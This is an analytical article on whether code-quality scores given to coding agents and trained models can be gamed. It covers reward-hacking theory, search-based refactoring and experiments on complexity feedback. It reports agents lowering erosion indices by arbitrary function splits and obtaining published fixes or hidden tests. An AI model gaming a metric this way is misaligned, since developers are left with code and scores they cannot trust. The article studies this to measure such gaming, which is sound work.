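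They also say that the measures create a "quality Pareto frontier" that keeps agents from gaming the score. An edit is a Pareto improvement if it raises at least one measure and lowers none, but many edits that lower one measure still raise a weighted sum. If edits moved each of three measures up or down at random, independently and by similar amounts, only one in eight would raise all three. About half would raise the weighted sum, the same proportion as for a single measure. Combining the measures changes which edits raise the score, but it doesn't make those edits rare, as a ban on lowering any measure would.

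### When can a proxy not be hacked?

A better formula might seem to be the answer. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any imperfect proxy is completely safe to optimise. They compare policies, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the true reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average and $J_2(\pi)$ its average score on the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies for which

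$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy is hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves a theorem about any set of policies that contains some policy and every slight variation of its action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value.

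An invented example shows why this condition is so demanding:

| What the agent does | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always extracts a useful function | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always leaves the code alone | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Always breaks the program | 0 | 0 |
| Extracts 60% of the time, breaks the program 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The score ranks the first three policies correctly, but the gaps between their scores don't match the gaps in quality. The mismatch shows up when policies are mixed at random. Moving from the mixed policy to leaving the code alone raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9 while quality drops from 0.6 to 0.5. Language models normally choose their output with some randomness, so such mixtures aren't artificial.

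The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the best possible, or only those that are nearly deterministic. The theorem relies on average reward being a sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often each occurs. This is true however the formula calculates those rewards, so adding caps, gates or logarithms makes no difference.

If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues' second theorem guarantees that there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small omission in this theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) all lie on one line. The guarantee is little practical help in designing a code score, because the proof constructs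 the proxy from the true reward, and nobody has a formula for true code quality.

Skalse and colleagues also give a simpler example that applies more directly to code scores. A robot can clean any combination of three rooms that are equally important to its owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, although it omits the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, a reward can safely omit things if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes. Code scores seem unlikely to meet that condition. A typical one omits whether names are accurate, whether the data structures suit the problem and whether the program does what its users need. Together, these surely matter more than nesting depth.

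The theorems assume finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current ones. Treating code quality as such a reward is an idealisation. A score can be hackable without any agent hacking it, because the definition requires only one pair of policies that the score ranks in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely an agent is to find them. The definition also counts harmless cases, such as an excellent program that scores poorly and that no agent chasing the score would produce. Under these conditions, the result rules out a guarantee that an imperfect code score is safe, but it does not show how often agents will game it.

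*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must first correlate with the true reward for some reference policy. It is hackable if the policy that scores highest on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For code, the reference could be an ordinary agent that hasn't been given a score to raise. A code-quality score would then be hackable if its highest-scoring agent wrote worse code than the ordinary agent, but not merely because it sometimes misranked two good refactorings.

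### Refactoring by search, before language models

Programs that edited code to raise a score existed long before language models. *Metrics Are Fitness Functions Too* (Harman and Clark, 2004) proposed using software metrics as the fitness function, the number that a search algorithm tries to raise. The algorithm applies refactorings, such as moving a method to another class, and uses the metrics to decide which results to keep.

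Many of these tools used combined scores. *MORCoRA* (2024) describes one that combined coupling (how much classes depend on each other), cohesion (how well the parts of a class belong together), complexity and stability. Another tool, Code-Imp, combined three quality attributes and was used to compare four search algorithms. Hill climbing, which accepts only improvements, and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse version to escape a local maximum, were both effective at finding higher fitness values.

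Suppose the search merges an `Invoice` class and a `Delivery` class that call each other often. The merge removes all the coupling between them but leaves one class with two unrelated jobs. The fitness function may still rise, depending on how it weights coupling against cohesion.

In *Experimental Assessment of Software Metrics Using Automated Refactoring* (2012), Ó Cinnéide, Tratt and colleagues used refactoring to study the metrics themselves and found that different measures of cohesion often gave conflicting results for the same edit. Simons, Singer and White surveyed software professionals for *Search-Based Refactoring: Metrics Are Not Enough* (2015) and found little or no correlation between the professionals' judgements and the metrics that refactoring tools commonly used. This suggests that a higher composite score was weak evidence of better code, even when the program raising it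 had no understanding of code, though a survey of opinions doesn't prove that the refactored programs were harder to maintain.

*MultiRefactor* (Mohan and Greer, 2017) tested individual metrics on five codebases with a tool that could apply 26 refactorings. Metrics of specific code elements were the most useful for driving change in the search. That is a practical reason to choose them, but a metric can be easy to change without being a good measure of quality. Later tools often kept several objectives separate, and *On the Opportunities of Green Computing* (2023) describes one that let developers approve, modify or reject each refactoring.

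### Models trained on quality scores

Training can optimize for a score more strongly than a prompt does, because it changes the model to make high-scoring output more likely. Developers see gaming when the reward comes from tests. For example, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that obtained a project's published fix instead of working one out. For quality rewards, the more detailed evidence comes from small models that write a single piece of code rather than agents that edit a repository.

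Zou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *D-LiFT*, trained three models of up to 3 billion parameters to improve decompiled code. For each function, the model wrote several versions, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score, D-Score, checks each version in a fixed order:

- Code that doesn't compile gets −3.
- Code that compiles but returns different values from the original program gets −2.
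- Code that returns the right values but makes a different number of calls to outside functions gets −1.5.
- Only code that passes all these checks gets a readability score, which lies between −1 and 1.

A gain in readability therefore can't make up for an error that the checks detect. But the readability score is a weighted sum of two older measures, so a gain in one can still make up for a loss in the other.

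Zou and colleagues tested the models on 725 functions that the decompiler had translated correctly. The best outputs from the three untrained models improved the D-Score of 509 functions, and the best outputs from the trained versions improved 616. Some of this gain was clearly real. For the smallest model, the trained version beat the untrained one on 355 functions, 135 of them by fixing a syntax error. The readability gains are less certain because Zou and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the results. They accepted the readability part of the score as valid because it combines two established measures. One of their examples also has a score of +1.275, which the formula can't produce.

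The D-Score paper reports no gaming, but it describes gaps that a model could exploit. For example, the behaviour check assumes that every call to an outside function returns the same value, so it may never explore one side of a later branch. If the model leaves out the code on that side, D-Score doesn't detect the omission, and the shorter function may look more readable.

The other gap showed up in functions that the decompiler had translated incorrectly. Zou and colleagues examined 25 of these functions whose D-Score a model had raised. In every case, the model had dealt with a variable of unknown type, usually by turning it into an array. This removed the compile error and raised the score, but it sometimes introduced an error in the program's behaviour, which, unlike the compile error, can go unnoticed. The 25 cases include output from untrained models, so they don't show that training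 caused this edit.

A composite reward can also leave out the most important property. In the first phase of the reward Liu and colleagues describe for SK2Decompile, another model for decompiled code, code that doesn't compile gets zero. Code that compiles gets 1, plus up to 1 more for using the same placeholder names as a reference version. The second phase rewards variable names similar to those in the reference. Neither phase tests the function on new inputs.

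*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) uses automated code analysis as part of the reward and reports gains in functionality, maintainability and a joint measure of the two. The joint measure is useful because a model can't raise it by producing tidy code that doesn't work.

In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) trained three models on Python problems with a reward that weighted format at 20%, the share of tests passed at 30% and quality at 50%. Their own library calculates quality as $1/(1+W)$, where $W$ is a sum of warnings weighted by severity. If that formula applies to a whole program, one that fails every test but has no warnings earns 0.70, while one that passes every test but has one medium-severity warning earns only about 0.64.

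Robeyns and Aitchison compared each model with a version trained without the quality reward. The two 3-billion-parameter models improved in quality and passed at least as many tests. The smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, gained 0.073 in quality, but the share of tests it passed fell from 30.5% to 21.7%. After weighting, the quality gain adds 0.037 to the reward and the lost tests subtract 0.026, so the net effect is a higher reward for code that passes fewer tests. This result comes from one small model, and the figures have no margin of error. Despite the drop in tests passed, Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that quality improved without any loss of correctness.

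To check for reward hacking, the researchers showed people pairs of solutions in random order, without naming the models, and asked which was better quality. People preferred the solution from the model trained on quality in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. This is good evidence that the model's higher score reflected something programmers value. But all the solutions came from Qwen 2.5 3B, which had also improved on the tests, so the check didn't cover the one model that had got worse at solving the problems.

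## Does lowering a complexity score simplify the code or only divide it?

Suppose a program has five functions. One has a complexity of 16 and 64 lines, so its mass in the erosion index is 16 × √64 = 128. The other four each have a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, so each has a mass of 16. Only the big function exceeds the complexity limit of 10, so the index is 128/192, or 0.67. An agent then splits the big function into three functions, each with a complexity of 6.

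| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion index | 0.67 | 0 |
| Decision points in the program | 27 | 27 |
| Functions | 5 | 7 |
| Sum of the functions' complexities | 32 | 34 |

All 15 of the big function's decision points are still in the program. The total complexity score has risen by 2, because every function's score starts at 1.

The split may still have been worth making. If the three functions read a file, check its contents and write the result, a reader can now study one of those jobs without the others, as with `handling_fee`. If they are only the first, middle and last third of the old function, this is another pointless split. The index is zero in both cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence. Chapados and colleagues collected several kinds in their experiment, much of which ran on a benchmark designed to make agents keep working on code they wrote earlier.

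### Why agents' code erodes

SlopCodeBench, a benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues, has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its code from the previous checkpoint, but has no memory of the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, and the agent never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages.

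Agents tend to patch new requirements into existing functions, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in a problem called `forge`. Over eight checkpoints, its `main()` function grew from 38 lines to 240, and the function's complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, `main()` read its command-line flags in a hand-written loop. Seven flags each had two nearly identical branches, one for `--flag value` and one for `--flag=value`, and the agent never wrote a helper for them.

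Erosion rose in 77% of the runs by 15 models. It averaged 0.68 across the agents' checkpoints and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python repositories. Newer models' code still has high erosion. On the leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra has an erosion of 0.559 at extra-high effort and 0.701 at medium, and Claude Opus 5.5 has 0.700.

*Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a post about an earlier version of the benchmark, gives an example of complexity that an agent could have removed instead of moving. Claude Opus 4.5 had written a 65-line function to read numbers in a circuit description. The next checkpoint also allowed an unknown value, X, and the agent copied the function with small changes into a second one of 75 lines. Using one function with an extra parameter would have saved more than 60 lines and the decisions in them. Splitting each of the two functions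 into smaller ones would have lowered the erosion index without removing any of those lines or decisions.

Asking for better code at the outset helps somewhat. When Orlanski and colleagues used a prompt listing wasteful patterns to avoid, erosion fell by 34 to 58% in three GPT models. But for two of them, quality still got worse between the first checkpoint and the last. The share of checkpoints that passed every test also fell, by 2.4 percentage points on average.

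### Five kinds of feedback

Chapados and colleagues wanted to know whether measurements during the work would do better. They compared five conditions:

- **No feedback.** The agent just did the task.
- **Reminder.** After each turn that changed code, the agent received general advice and no measurements.
- **Complexity report.** The agent received the same advice, plus a list of the functions it had just changed whose complexity exceeded 6.
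- **Coverage report.** The agent received the same advice, plus a list of changed functions with lines that its own tests didn't run.
- **Both reports.** The agent received both lists with the advice.

The reminder works like a placebo in a drug trial. If an agent writes better code simply because a message keeps interrupting it with advice, the reminder group's code will improve too. The difference between the groups is therefore the effect of adding the measurements.

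The message's advice was fairly sensible. Besides recommending named helpers, it told the agent to read the whole function and identify its separate responsibilities, use early returns instead of deep nesting, and replace repeated branches with shared logic or lookup tables. It ruled out arbitrary wrappers and told the agent to put correctness first and not to "scatter closely related logic across meaningless helpers". So an agent that split a function well was following the advice.

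The researchers tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. Each model had to solve 35 SlopCodeBench problems, rebuild 25 Python libraries from their specifications (the Commit0 benchmark), and make 35 updates, each taking one of six existing projects to its next release (SWE-EVO). The researchers analysed 4,568 of the 4,700 runs.

Nera Software employs two of the three authors and owns the measuring tool, so it has an interest in the result. However, the researchers fixed the wording of the messages and the main comparisons in advance, and they labelled the analyses they added later.

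The design can't separate the effect of the measurement from the effect of the target, because agents in the reminder group were never told that the limit was 6. An agent told once to keep every function at 6 or below might have done just as well without any reports, and Chapados and colleagues suggest testing that.

### What happened to erosion

The table shows the erosion index under the reminder and how much each condition changed the index. The reminder is compared with no feedback, and the other conditions are compared with the reminder.

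| | Index with reminder | Effect of reminder | Complexity report | Both reports | Coverage report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SlopCodeBench** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek | 0.430 | −0.202 | −0.428 | −0.433 | +0.067 |
| GLM | 0.530 | −0.180 | −0.529 | −0.504 | +0.056 |
| Haiku | 0.046 | −0.383 | −0.045 | −0.045 | +0.014 |
| Luna | 0.696 | −0.133 | −0.692 | −0.687 | +0.108 |
| **Commit0** | | | | | |
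| DeepSeek | 0.251 | −0.002 | −0.123 | −0.070 | +0.007 |
| GLM | 0.231 | −0.021 | −0.120 | −0.096 | +0.015 |
| Haiku | 0.122 | −0.078 | −0.070 | −0.054 | +0.021 |
| Luna | 0.311 | −0.036 | −0.266 | −0.261 | 0.000 |

On SlopCodeBench, the complexity report removed nearly all the erosion that remained under the reminder. On both benchmarks in the table, the complexity report lowered every model's index, whether alone or combined with coverage, and every 95% interval excludes zero. The pooled effect of the complexity report alone was −0.246 on SlopCodeBench (95% interval −0.261 to −0.230) and −0.112 on Commit0 (−0.138 to −0.087).

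The pooled figure for SlopCodeBench doesn't match the result for any of the four models. It gives more weight to precise estimates, and Haiku's is the most precise because Haiku had almost no erosion to reduce. Erosion fell by between 0.43 and 0.69 for the other three models.

On SlopCodeBench, the advice alone lowered Haiku's index by 0.383, and adding the measurements lowered it by only another 0.045. Without the reminder group, which received only the advice, the whole drop would have seemed to come from the measurements. The advice also helped the other three models on SlopCodeBench, but the measurements helped them much more.

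Coverage feedback alone made erosion worse on SlopCodeBench, by 0.057 in the pooled estimate (0.044 to 0.070). A likely reason is that agents spent their effort on tests and gave less attention to the advice about structure. DeepSeek's results on Commit0 fit this explanation. By the end of the runs, it had brought 46% of the functions listed in the complexity report within the limit when it received that report alone, but only 23% when it also received the coverage report. Coverage also took the longest to measure. For the two models timed on SlopCodeBench, rerunning the agent's tests typically added 33 to 44% to the model's own running time.

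On SWE-EVO, the index fell by only about 0.004 from a starting average of 0.330, and in each comparison the interval excluded zero for just two of the four models. Most of the code in those projects predated the agent's work, and the report listed only functions the agent had changed.

The agents clearly acted on the complexity reports. On SlopCodeBench, 94 to 97% of the listed functions were within the limit by the end, compared with 4 to 18% of over-limit functions under the reminder. But this makes the near-zero erosion less impressive than it looks, because if every function has a complexity of 6 or less, the share above 10 has to be zero, however the agent lowered the complexity.

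### Undoing the splits

To find out how much of the drop came from splitting, Chapados and colleagues recalculated the index as if every function with a single caller had been written inside that caller, which programmers call inlining. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the agent kept part of the big function and moved the rest into two helpers that only that function calls. Inlining puts the 15 decisions back together and the index returns to 0.67, so the whole drop came from splitting. If the agent had instead merged two copies of some code into one helper with two callers, the recalculation would leave that helper separate.

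On SlopCodeBench, 8 to 18% of the drop in the index remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. These remaining differences all have intervals that exclude zero, so something besides single-use helpers caused a small part of the drop. Haiku's original drop was only about 0.045, and most or all of it remained.

On Commit0, between 3 and 46% of the drop remained, depending on the model and on whether it got one report or both. Only three of the eight remaining differences have intervals that exclude zero: both of Luna's, and DeepSeek's with the complexity report alone. For the other five, the whole drop could have come from moving code into functions with one caller.

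The rest of the drop was not necessarily gaming. `handling_fee` has one caller too, so inlining would undo it along with the pointless split. The calculation also inlines helpers in the reminder group's code and helpers that a library's original authors wrote. The index may also be near its ceiling. If inlining leaves most of a program in a few enormous functions, the index will be close to 1 in both groups, leaving little room for them to differ.

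Counting branches avoids these problems, because splitting code doesn't remove branches. With the complexity report alone, DeepSeek's programs on Commit0 had 1% more branches than under the reminder, although their erosion had halved. GLM's count didn't change. These results are very close to the invented example, in which the index fell but every decision remained. Luna's programs had 16% fewer branches, so some of its improvement was real simplification.

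The results on SlopCodeBench are better. When DeepSeek, GLM and Luna received only the complexity report, their programs had 14 to 16% fewer branches and were 3 to 7% shorter. The share of hidden tests they passed changed by at most 2 percentage points in either direction, and none of those changes was distinguishable from zero. This seems to me the strongest evidence in the study that the feedback made code simpler, because programs with fewer branches did about as well on the tests.

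Some of the missing branches may have moved into data. The advice recommended lookup tables, and a table with five entries replaces five branches. The table is usually easier to read, but it still contains the same rules, so the branch count makes the program look simpler than it is.

Other measures that the agents never saw mostly agree. On SlopCodeBench, the same three models wrote less duplicated and wasteful code, and the hidden tests ran a larger share of it (for Luna, only when it received the complexity report alone). The benchmark's own erosion score also fell, but it uses nearly the same formula as the index, so it adds little independent evidence. On Commit0, the complexity report had no detectable effect on how much of the code the hidden tests ran.

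Chapados and colleagues also read the code behind the 20 largest reductions in the DeepSeek and GLM runs. In 17 of them, the agent had divided the code into named concepts that someone could test separately. They call this review illustrative, and the 20 largest reductions aren't a random sample. Still, an agent trying only to lower the score would have had the most to gain from arbitrary splits in these cases, and most of the splits were sensible. DeepSeek and GLM are also the models whose branch counts on Commit0 barely changed, so dividing code without simplifying it can be good work.

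### The same complexity in different places

A separate experiment found a similar pattern on one larger task. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, Sagenschneider (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 make 60 successive changes to one part of a web application. One version used Spring, a common Java framework in which each new rule usually goes into an existing method. The other used OfficeFloor, in which each rule becomes a new function connected to the rest. The comparison between frameworks needs caution because Sagenschneider created OfficeFloor and there was only one application per framework. The effect of the instructions within each version is more useful here.

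In one condition, the prompt contained the formula for a structural cost score and told the agent to optimise it. Sagenschneider measured the erosion index separately:

| | Erosion, plain request | Erosion, with formula | Total complexity, plain request | Total complexity, with formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.087 | 0.008 | 652 | 642 |
| OfficeFloor | 0.126 | 0.023 | 656 | 597 |

In the Spring version, erosion fell by about 90% and total complexity by less than 2%. In the OfficeFloor version, the 60 changes added 246 points of total complexity with the formula, about a fifth less than the 305 added without it. The erosion figures vary a lot between runs, but their contrast with the totals is clear.

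Some of the complexity in the Spring version also moved into classes that the framework calls automatically, such as filters. The number of these classes rose from 3 per run to about 11. A reader who starts at the method that handles a request and follows its calls will never reach them.

Not all concentrated complexity needs breaking up. Ten of the 60 changes involved self-contained algorithms, such as normalising phone numbers or checking a card-style checksum, which need many branches wherever the code is placed. The erosion index counts a checksum function with a complexity of 19 the same way as a method that reached 19 because people kept adding rules to it. An agent given a firm complexity limit has to split both.

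### What a cut costs

Splitting a function also has a price that the erosion index leaves out, because the pieces have to pass values to each other. Sagenschneider (2026), in *What extraction cannot slim, and whether function injection can*, puts a number on it. A tool searches for ways to cut a long method into shorter ones and gives each extracted piece $p$ a cost based on its inputs $i_p$ and outputs $o_p$:

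$$\text{cost}(p) = i_p + r(o_p) + 1, \qquad r(o) = \begin{cases} o & \text{if } o \le 1 \\ 3o & \text{if } o \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

The 1 is for the new name and call. When there are two or more outputs, each adds three points, because a Java method can return only one value and the programmer has to create a record to hold them.

Suppose the agent extracts two pieces from the 64-line function. If each piece takes one value and returns one, the cost formula gives 3 + 3 = 6. If each needs five values from the surrounding code and returns one, the formula gives 7 + 7 = 14, and anyone reading a piece has to keep track of five values from elsewhere. The erosion index is zero in both cases. A low result doesn't prove that a cut was sensible, since the formula doesn't measure whether the piece has a clear purpose, but a high result is a good reason to inspect the cut.

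Some long methods can't be split cleanly. Sagenschneider ran the tool on 168,466 Java methods of 26 lines or more from 580 repositories. For 22.9% of them, it found no way to split the method into pieces of at most 25 lines, each with a single exit, at most five inputs and at most one output. Early returns were a common obstacle. A `return` inside an extracted piece exits only that piece, so the caller may need an extra check to determine whether it should return too, which adds another decision to the code.

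These are one tool's rules, and the limit is on length, not complexity. But the finding suggests that with a limit on every function, an agent will sometimes have to choose between splitting a function awkwardly and redesigning it properly. The awkward split takes less work and satisfies the limit just as well.

### Did the code still work?

Correctness was the main outcome that Chapados and colleagues planned to measure, and they found no clear effect on it. For any one model on any benchmark, the 95% interval for the effect of the two reports together includes zero. The pooled changes, in percentage points, were:

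- **Commit0:** +3.1 (−0.1 to +6.3) in the share of hidden tests passed.
- **SlopCodeBench:** −1.7 (−3.6 to +0.1) in the same measure.
- **SWE-EVO:** +2.7 (−0.2 to +5.6) in the share of initially failing tests that the agent fixed, which counts as zero if the agent broke a test that should have kept passing.

The gain on Commit0 is fragile. It includes runs that scored zero because the hidden tests couldn't load or finish running on the agent's code. Without those runs, and with the runs the researchers added later, the difference was +0.1 (−1.3 to +1.5). The researchers had also excluded 36 runs in which agents got hold of hidden tests or finished library code.

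On SlopCodeBench, the combined reports may have led agents to pass fewer hidden tests than the reminder did. A second analysis, which modelled the test counts for all four models together, gave an odds ratio of 0.82 (0.70 to 0.96), meaning the odds of passing a hidden test were about 18% lower with the reports. On a problem where 75% of the tests would pass with the reminder, about 71% would pass with the reports. Some runs also had no result. Counting these as zero increased the pooled loss from 1.7 points to 4.0, and the interval no longer included zero.

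Chapados and colleagues claim in their abstract that complexity feedback reduces erosion "without affecting held-out correctness", which is too strong for the combined reports. They later acknowledge that they can't rule out a small drop in correctness on SlopCodeBench. The complexity report alone looks safer there, with a pooled change of +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8).

Sagenschneider's agents did more damage. With the formula in the prompt, the share of late checkpoints that passed every test up to that point fell from 27% to 3% in the Spring version and from 33% to 28% in the OfficeFloor version. Almost every new rule worked when the agent added it, so the failures came from breaking older rules. But a plain request for well-structured code, with no score, also cut the Spring figure to 11%, so the damage may come from repeatedly restructuring working code, whatever prompts it. These averages are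 rough, because each condition had only ten runs and most were either near zero or much higher.

If lower erosion made code easier to extend, correctness should eventually improve somewhat. Chapados and colleagues expect this gain in larger programs, and point out that many failures come from misread specifications, which simpler code can't fix. There is little sign of the gain so far. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.018) between a program's erosion and the agent's pass rate at the next checkpoint. Erosion's correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was 0.167, compared with 0.502 for a plain line count.

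Sagenschneider tested understanding more directly by giving the finished code to a fresh agent and asking it to recover the rules. The agent recovered 64% of them from the Spring version written with the plain request and 69% from the Spring version written with the formula, which had less erosion. Across all five conditions, though, it recovered 3.7 percentage points more (1.4 to 5.9) from the Spring versions than from the OfficeFloor versions, which spread the rules over many small functions. Sagenschneider suggests that rules kept in one place may be easier to read in one pass, although the test may also be a weak measure of understanding.

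## What gets worse when an overall health score rises?

CodeHealth counts long functions, deep nesting and duplicated code as smells. Unlike the erosion index, it also counts long argument lists, so an agent that clumsily splits a long function into pieces that need many arguments loses some of the points it gains. Hagatulah and colleagues gave an agent this score and counted each smell before and after the agent worked.

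They used 24,620 solutions to programming-contest problems: 9,825 in C++, 9,795 in Java and 5,000 in Python. Each solution is a single file, typically 100 to 170 lines long, and comes with tests that feed it input and compare its output. The agent refactored every file twice and never saw the tests. In the unguided run, they prompted it to improve maintainability, reread the result and repeat if it found more problems. In the guided run, they prompted it to follow CodeHealth "strictly" and to use CodeScene's review tool.

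The model was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open-weight model that fits on one graphics card, so a leading model might do better. Besides the score, the guided agent had different instructions and an outside check on its work. The study had no equivalent of the reminder group in Chapados and colleagues' experiment to separate their effects.

### What the agent did without a score

When the agent chose its own refactorings, it mostly renamed things. Variable renames made up 41% of its refactorings in Java and 57% in Python, while Extract Method made up 6% and 5%. CodeHealth rose in fewer than half of the files.

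Hagatulah and colleagues call such edits cosmetic, but that judgment depends partly on what CodeHealth measures. None of the smells they list concerns names, so changing `a` to `weight` can't raise the score, even if it helps a reader more than any other edit to a contest program full of one-letter variables.

They also say that agents show the same habit in real projects, but the evidence for this has weakened. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 14,998 Java commits by agents, nearly nine in ten of them by OpenAI's Codex. Their first version counted 15,451 refactorings and described agents' refactoring as dominated by small, local edits. A revised version counts 51,412 refactorings in the same commits and finds that agents refactor much more like people. Edits confined to the inside of a method make up 27.6% of agents' refactorings and 24.4% of people's.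 Agents rename variables about twice as often, but these renames are only 7.6% of their refactorings, compared with 3.3% of people's.

Some of the gap between the field and the experiment must come from differences in the files. A single contest program has few classes to move or interfaces to change, so renames make up a larger share of the remaining changes.

The other field study they cite, *How do Agents Refactor* (Ottenhof, Penner and colleagues, 2026), found that agents mainly changed annotations, the labels such as `@Override` that Java programmers attach to code. But Claude Code made 16,780 of the sample's 36,196 refactorings in 22 commits. Those commits account for over nine tenths of the three most common kinds of edit, so the finding mostly reflects a few very large batches of annotation changes.

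Neither field study found that agents' refactoring usually removes smells. The median change in Horikawa and colleagues' sample was zero. Developers don't do obviously better, since their refactoring commits added 2.4 smells on average in Ottenhof and colleagues' sample from projects without agents. Among the agents, only Cursor did significantly worse than that, based on just seven commits.

### Higher scores and more broken programs

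With CodeHealth to follow, the agent raised the score far more often, and its programs passed their tests slightly less often:

| | Score rose | Passed all tests | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++, unguided | 30.6% | 62.1% | 17.6% |
| C++, guided | 69.6% | 59.8% | 42.8% |
| Java, unguided | 46.9% | 77.2% | 33.6% |
| Java, guided | 81.8% | 68.6% | 54.8% |
| Python, unguided | 43.0% | 82.4% | 34.4% |
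| Python, guided | 77.2% | 78.7% | 60.3% |

The last column shows the rate of effective refactorings, Hagatulah and colleagues' main measure, which rose by 21 to 26 percentage points. Subtracting this rate from the first column gives the share of runs that ended with a higher score but a program that failed its tests. That share roughly doubled, from 13% to 27% in both C++ and Java and from 9% to 17% in Python.

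The doubling happened mainly because guidance raised the scores of many more files. Among the files whose score rose, the proportion that failed went from 42% to 39% in C++, from 28% to 33% in Java and from 20% to 22% in Python. With guidance, a higher score was therefore still about as unreliable a sign that the program worked.

The loss in C++ may be due to tool failures. In 674 guided runs, 575 of them in C++, the CodeScene tool server failed before the agent had produced anything, and the researchers count these as failed refactorings. Without these runs, the guided pass rate in C++ would be about 63.5%, slightly above the unguided rate, although the two rates would no longer cover exactly the same files. In Java, excluding them recovers less than one of the 8.6 points lost.

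With guidance, the agent also shifted toward Extract Method, which rose from 6% to 45% of refactorings in Java and from 5% to 24% in Python. These shares somewhat exaggerate the shift because the guided agent also made far fewer renames. In Java, the number of extractions roughly tripled, from about 11,100 to 34,900, while variable renames fell from about 70,800 to 12,400.

Guided runs used three to five times as many tokens as unguided runs. Because more guided runs succeeded, the number of tokens used per effective refactoring rose by less, to between 1.7 and 3.2 times the unguided number.

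### Where the smells went

The average score rose because the guided agent removed a great many long and complicated functions. Other smells became more common. These are the counts for Java:

| Smell | Before | After, unguided | After, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Method (70 lines or more) | 2,018 | 925 | 78 |
| Complex Conditional (several conditions joined in one test) | 10,825 | 7,960 | 4,246 |
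| Complex Method (complexity of 9 or more) | 11,414 | 10,462 | 5,876 |
| Deep, Nested Complexity (four levels or more) | 5,635 | 4,883 | 2,410 |
| Bumpy Road (several nested blocks in a row) | 9,441 | 9,316 | 5,784 |
| Code Duplication | 7,857 | 8,505 | 7,529 |
| Excess Arguments (more than four) | 1,080 | 2,823 | 4,825 |
| Primitive Obsession (many plain numbers or strings passed around) | 2,274 | 3,398 | 6,078 |
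| String-Heavy Arguments | 39 | 60 | 138 |
| Constructor Over-Injection (more than five arguments) | 23 | 28 | 198 |

Across all twelve types of smell reported for Java, including two that the table leaves out, the types that became less common fell by a total of about 24,000 and the types that became more common rose by about 7,800. That is about one smell added for every three removed. In C++ it was nearly one for every two. These totals treat every smell as equally serious, which CodeHealth doesn't, but they give a rough idea of how much got worse.

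A single extraction shows where the new smells come from. Suppose a contest program has a `main` method of 90 lines, which the tool reports as a Large Method. It reads a weight limit, a rate and a surcharge into local variables, and later runs this loop:

```java
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    int weight = in.nextInt();
    int kind = in.nextInt();
    if (weight > limit) {
        total += (weight - limit) * rate;
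        if (kind == HEAVY) {
            total += surcharge;
        }
    }
}
```

The agent moves the calculation into a helper and replaces the outer `if` with a call to it:

```java
static int itemFee(int weight, int kind, int limit,
                   int rate, int surcharge) {
    if (weight <= limit) {
        return 0;
    }
    int fee = (weight - limit) * rate;
    return kind == HEAVY ? fee + surcharge : fee;
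}
```

`main` is now shorter and less nested, and a few more extractions like this will bring it under 70 lines. But the extracted calculation can no longer use `main`'s local variables, so every value has to be passed as an argument. It takes five arguments, one more than the Excess Arguments rule allows. All five are plain integers, which counts towards Primitive Obsession. This is a real danger here, because a programmer who later writes `itemFee(kind, weight, ...)` by mistake will get the wrong fee without a compiler error.

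A more careful refactoring would put `weight` and `kind` into an `Item` and the three settings into a `Tariff`, leaving two arguments that nobody can swap by accident. The guided agent seldom did this. It may have lacked the skill, or the prompt may have discouraged it by forbidding any changes "except those strictly necessary" to fix the reported issues. The agent could see the new smells by calling the tool again, and its instructions were to keep going until there were none.

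Code with a new Excess Arguments smell may be no worse than before. The calculation depended on the same five values when it was inside `main`, where no rule counted them, and the helper's first line at least lists them. Something similar may explain why Code Duplication in C++ rose from 2,253 cases to 3,614. The rule compares functions with each other, so two similar blocks inside one long function don't count until an agent turns each into a function. Some of what looks like new damage could be old damage that the tool can now detect, but nobody has measured how much.

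The unguided runs show the same tendency more weakly, and Hagatulah and colleagues conclude that guidance amplifies it. The Java results support this conclusion. Primitive Obsession grew by about one case for every ten extractions, with or without guidance. Excess Arguments grew by one case for every six extractions without guidance and one for every nine with it. By this rough measure, the guided agent split code much more often but did not add more of these problems per extraction.

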